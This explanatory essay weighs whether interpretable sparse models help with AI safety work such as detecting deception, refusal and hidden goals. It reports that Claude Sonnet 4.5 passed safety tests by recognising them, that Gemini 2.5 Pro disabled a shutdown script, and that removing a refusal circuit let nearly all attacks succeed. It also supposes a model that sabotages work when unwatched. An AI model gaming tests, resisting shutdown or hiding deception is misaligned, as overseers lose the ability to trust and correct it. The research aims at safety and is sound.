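The best example in a language model is the circuit that counts brackets. Gao and colleagues used it to predict, correctly, that the model would close some lists wrongly. Anyone who tested long enough lists would have found one of these failures, but the circuit gave the researchers a reason to try such lists. A safety researcher would like to do the same for deception, by reading the mechanism, working out when it would produce a lie, and checking whether it does.

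Brackets are an unusually easy case. Anyone can find the right answer by counting them, but whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes, so researchers would first have to find that belief inside the model. The bracket task also ends with a choice between two tokens, while a deceptive plan could extend over thousands of words and many actions. The circuit's answer depends on one number, the estimated depth, so a person can calculate when it will be wrong, but a decision to deceive might depend on the model's goals, its guess about who is watching and its view of the consequences.

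Models that can only continue short Python programs are also not capable enough to plan to mislead their developers, so researchers can't study deception in them. For that, researchers need either a much more capable sparse model or a way to connect a sparse model to a capable dense one.

### A sparse model for a narrow subject

Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to connect a sparse model to a frontier model, and training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think this could be valuable for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

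To study deception, researchers might collect situations in which the large model sometimes misleads people, and train the sparse model and its bridges on them. They would look for a circuit in the sparse model that separates honest answers from misleading ones. They would then change a node in that circuit, send the change through a bridge, and see whether the large model became more honest.

If this worked, it could expose a problem and suggest a repair. Guaranteeing safety would be much harder, because the explanation would cover only the situations the researchers had collected, and the model might deceive people for different reasons elsewhere. The sparse model would also have to be capable enough to reproduce the relevant computation, which may be difficult if the large model's deception depends on much of what it has learned.

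No one seems to have published an attempt to study deception, refusal or goal-seeking this way, using a model trained to be simpler inside. The nearest follow-up is by Sheng and Fu, whose sparse models choose steps in short logical proofs and process at most 128 tokens at a time. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, has guessed that extending the method to existing models is feasible, but the main evidence is still OpenAI's two demonstrations, on quotation marks and colons.

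### How large is a circuit for refusing?

Daniel Kokotajlo asked Gao and colleagues about the circuitry for high-level goals. Nobody has isolated it, but there is some evidence about refusal, which is probably simpler.

*Refusal steering* changes a model's internal activity to make it refuse more or less often. According to *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), 28–48% of the components that feed into this mechanism can reproduce 88–101% of its effect. The paper calls this sparse, but if a model had 1,000 such components, people would still have to explain 280 to 480 of them, and each could be a whole attention head or MLP block. About half of the dimensions of the residual stream also carry the signal.

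*SafeSeek* (2026) reports a much smaller circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, containing a tiny fraction of the model's parameters. Removing it raised the success rate of attacks from 0.8% to 96.9%, with little effect on general ability. When the researchers kept only the circuit, no attacks succeeded, but a circuit that refused every request would produce the same result. The removal test is better evidence that the circuit matters to the full model. It also shows a danger of locating safety mechanisms, since anyone who has the model's weights can then remove those mechanisms.

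These results are hard to compare because the studies count different things. Even a short list of parameters may still be hard to understand. Both studies used ordinary, dense models. If researchers can isolate refusal in a dense model, a sparse one would have to reveal something more to be an improvement, such as how the model decides which requests are harmful.

### Turning named concepts up and down

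Concept-based language models are designed so that people can repair them as well as inspect them. In Steerling-8B, each named concept has its own direction, a list of numbers that the model uses to make its predictions. Madsen and colleagues can therefore strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model. People can also steer ordinary models this way, but they first have to estimate the direction from the model's activity, and different methods give different estimates.

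To amplify a concept, they add its direction to the model's hidden state at every layer from a chosen depth onwards. Adding the same amount of each direction would have a larger effect for some concepts than others, so they scale each one to have the same maximum effect on any word's score. For example, if one unit of a direction raises the score of its most closely related word by 0.5 and the target is an increase of 5, they add 10 units.

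Suppression is harder to get right. The obvious approach is to subtract the concept's contribution from the score of every word. Suppose a concept for publishing contributes 1.5 to "publisher" and −0.5 to "breakpoints". Subtracting twice these amounts lowers the score of "publisher" by 3 but raises the score of "breakpoints" by 1, so the model may start to write about breakpoints for no good reason. Madsen and colleagues saw this happen with a real publishing concept. Their solution was to subtract only the positive contributions:

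new score = old score − s · ReLU(contribution)

Here s sets the strength of the suppression. "Publisher" becomes less likely as before, but the score of "breakpoints" stays the same. They combine this with a push away from the concept in the earlier layers.

This gives precise control over subject matter, which could help a developer stop a model from discussing a particular topic. Removing a harmful behaviour is a different problem, because a fraudulent email, for example, rarely contains the word "fraud". A control that makes such words less likely might leave the fraud intact or even make it harder to notice. The concept labels describe a passage's subject, purpose and style, but not whether the model represents its claims as true.

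Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble something it has written. That might help a developer find the source of a fault, but the search only measures similarity. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that removing those passages would have changed the output. No one seems to have published a test of whether these controls reduce deception or other dangerous behaviour better than steering an ordinary model does.

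### What researchers have found in ordinary models

The clearest case of a model's internals revealing a missed problem comes from a dense model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic tested the model before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

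A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activity, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. This showed that its perfect score was misleading, even though the researchers understood little about how it recognised tests. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better, despite years of research on the method.

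Some of the misbehaviour may have come from the intervention itself, because changing a model's activity can have side effects. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it misbehave more. Still, a simpler model would have to improve on this result to justify a loss of capability.

Some problems can be solved without looking inside a model. Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They guessed from the model's written reasoning that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

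Researchers have also tested whether a classifier built from a few readable features works better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. They expected it would, but it mostly did not. The features came from sparse autoencoders, not from a model trained to be simple, so the result does not rule out a benefit from training for simplicity. It does show that people should test for that benefit instead of assuming it. Barez and colleagues report that simple classifiers trained on a dense model's activity have become a standard way to detect refusal and implanted backdoors.

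### Making robustness easier to prove

Simplicity has helped more with proving how a model behaves than with inspecting it. Xiao and colleagues trained digit classifiers to resist small changes to an image. Each classifier had two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. Sparse weights let a solver prove robustness for far more images and cut its average time per image from about 2,970 seconds to about 12.

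The main remaining obstacle was the ReLU function. Suppose every pixel can change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver calculates lower and upper bounds for the input to each neuron. If the input must stay between 2 and 3, the neuron is always on and behaves like a linear function. If the input could be between −1 and 2, the solver may have to check two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. Ten such neurons could produce 1,024 combinations.

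Xiao and colleagues call a neuron *stable* on an image if none of the allowed changes can switch it on or off. They added a penalty for unstable neurons:

penalty = −tanh(1 + u · l)

For the neuron with inputs between 2 and 3, u · l is 6 and the penalty is about −1. For the one with inputs between −1 and 2, u · l is −2 and the penalty is about 0.76. Training can lower the penalty by moving a neuron's whole input range to one side of zero. In one comparison, training with the penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made the solver 65 times faster, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. Weaker penalties made the solver 4 to 13 times faster on digits and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

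The table compares networks with and without this penalty. All had sparse weights and were trained against attacks. The fourth column gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under a strong attack, and the last gives the percentage that the solver could prove safe within two minutes per image.

| Images and largest change | Stability penalty | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Proved robust |
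|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | No | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Yes | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | No | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | Yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |

For digits, the penalty increased the number of proofs with almost no drawbacks. The results for photographs are more ambiguous. A network's true robustness must lie between the last two columns, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed and a slower solver might prove more. That range is 7% to 31% without the penalty and 20% to 27% with it. The network trained with the penalty has nearly three times as many proofs, but it could be less robust than the other. It is also ten points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

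Larger networks were harder to prove robust, even when they did well under attack. On images of digits with changes of up to 0.3, a network with four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons was correct 93.25% of the time under attack, compared with 92.05% for the smaller network. But the solver proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images it tried with the larger network, compared with 80.68% with the smaller one. Xiao and colleagues' success therefore depended partly on keeping their networks small.

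### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross and colleagues wanted guarantees about a whole task instead of small changes to individual images. Their transformers pick the largest of four numbers, and each has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough to check them all.

The researchers first worked out how the transformers found the largest number in a list. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so it reads mostly from the largest number. It then copies that number to the output. The researchers used this explanation to write shorter proofs.

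One proof starts by checking lists with no more than three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is right on certain simple lists built from a longer list's numbers, it must be right on the longer list too. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the most damaging one is present.

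A proof tests an explanation more strictly than freezing the parts outside a circuit at their average values, because it must allow for the worst case in everything unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that proofs can be used to judge explanations, since an accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee and a simple one gives a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for the link between accuracy and stronger guarantees. Among proofs that made the same simplification, the guarantee was usually stronger for models whose weights fitted that simplification better.

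Small errors were the main obstacle. In these models, the product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets. Replacing that product with its main pattern causes little error. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the estimated error is orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee becomes useless. This happened in a model with only one layer, and Gross and colleagues suspect that deeper networks will often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead, which would be easier than proving what happens in the worst case but wouldn't provide a guarantee.

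*Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers on the method, from 2024 and 2025. Somani's narrow proof at the scale of GPT-2 is more recent.

### Why these are not proofs about goals

Xiao and colleagues wanted to prove an exactly defined property, that the network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of a given one. Nobody can yet write an equally exact statement that a model is not trying to gain power. A proof of that would also have to cover the conversations, documents and computer systems the model might encounter after release.

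Robustness to small changes in input is weak evidence about a model's goals. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it thinks people are watching and sabotages its work whenever it is sure they are not. Changing a few words in either situation might make no difference, so the model could be proved robust in both. The dangerous change in behaviour happens between the two situations, which are very different.

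A guarantee about average performance can also allow rare but serious failures. Gross and colleagues' guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on up to about 787,000 of the 16.8 million lists. That may not matter for finding the largest number. But a model that acted against its users in one conversation out of 10,000 would easily satisfy a 95% guarantee, and one such conversation might be enough to cause serious harm.

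### How much capability is understanding worth?

The lack of a clear safety success is part of a wider dispute about whether researchers should try to understand models completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that they should. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can confuse or mislead. Understanding the model's mechanism is like using a proper debugger, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Such understanding would be most useful when several explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well, for example when it may or may not be scheming. Gao also expects deep understanding to remain useful as models change, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will fail.

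As evidence of progress, Gao compares sparse models with a well-known 2022 circuit that used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the MLP blocks. Sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because researchers trained the sparse models to be readable. Neurons and connections picked at random from those models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

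In the comments, one critic argued that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changed the answer. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simpler tools may stop working once developers rely on them. For example, a model trained to avoid setting off a lie detector may learn to hide its lies. Someone who understood why the model was lying might be able to fix the cause instead.

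In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems in current ones. The team starts with the simplest tools, such as prompting and steering, and develops new ones only if those fail. It sees "no signs" that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough for frontier use, and is wary of drawing conclusions from toy models or even GPT-2 Small. The second point is a serious objection to most of the evidence on simplicity pressure, which comes from networks the size of GPT-2 Small or smaller. The team does not want ambitious interpretability work to stop, but thinks it should have to show results on the same practical tasks.

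*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI behaves because the field rests on a flawed assumption. "Failed" seems too strong, because partial understanding has helped researchers uncover hidden goals and investigate the causes of deception in real models. But those successes came from dense models, so they do little to support giving up capability to make models simpler. OpenAI says that reverse engineering has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning, though it warns that relying entirely on that reasoning would be brittle.

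These positions lead to different decisions about money and capability. Gao's argument supports paying for a readable model that is used only for research. OpenAI would then pay the high cost of sparse weights only for research models, and what it learned from them might apply to many others. On Google DeepMind's view, a developer should give up capability only if the simpler model gives better results on a real safety task than cheap tools applied to an ordinary model. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, developers have little reason to give up any capability to reverse-engineer a model.

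Some methods have low enough overhead that a developer could plausibly use them. Sparse attention reduces capability only slightly, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that their concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's weights. These methods explain less than sparse weights might, and no one has shown that they help with safety.

Google DeepMind describes an exercise that could be adapted to test whether a simpler model helps people find unsafe behaviour. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Someone could repeat this with an ordinary model and a version with sparse attention, giving both the same hidden goal and randomly assigning teams to them. All the teams would have the same amount of time and could use any method. If the teams with the sparse version found the goal more often, readability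 would have helped with a task that matters for safety. If the other teams did just as well by questioning or steering the model, even a small loss of capability would be hard to justify on these grounds.
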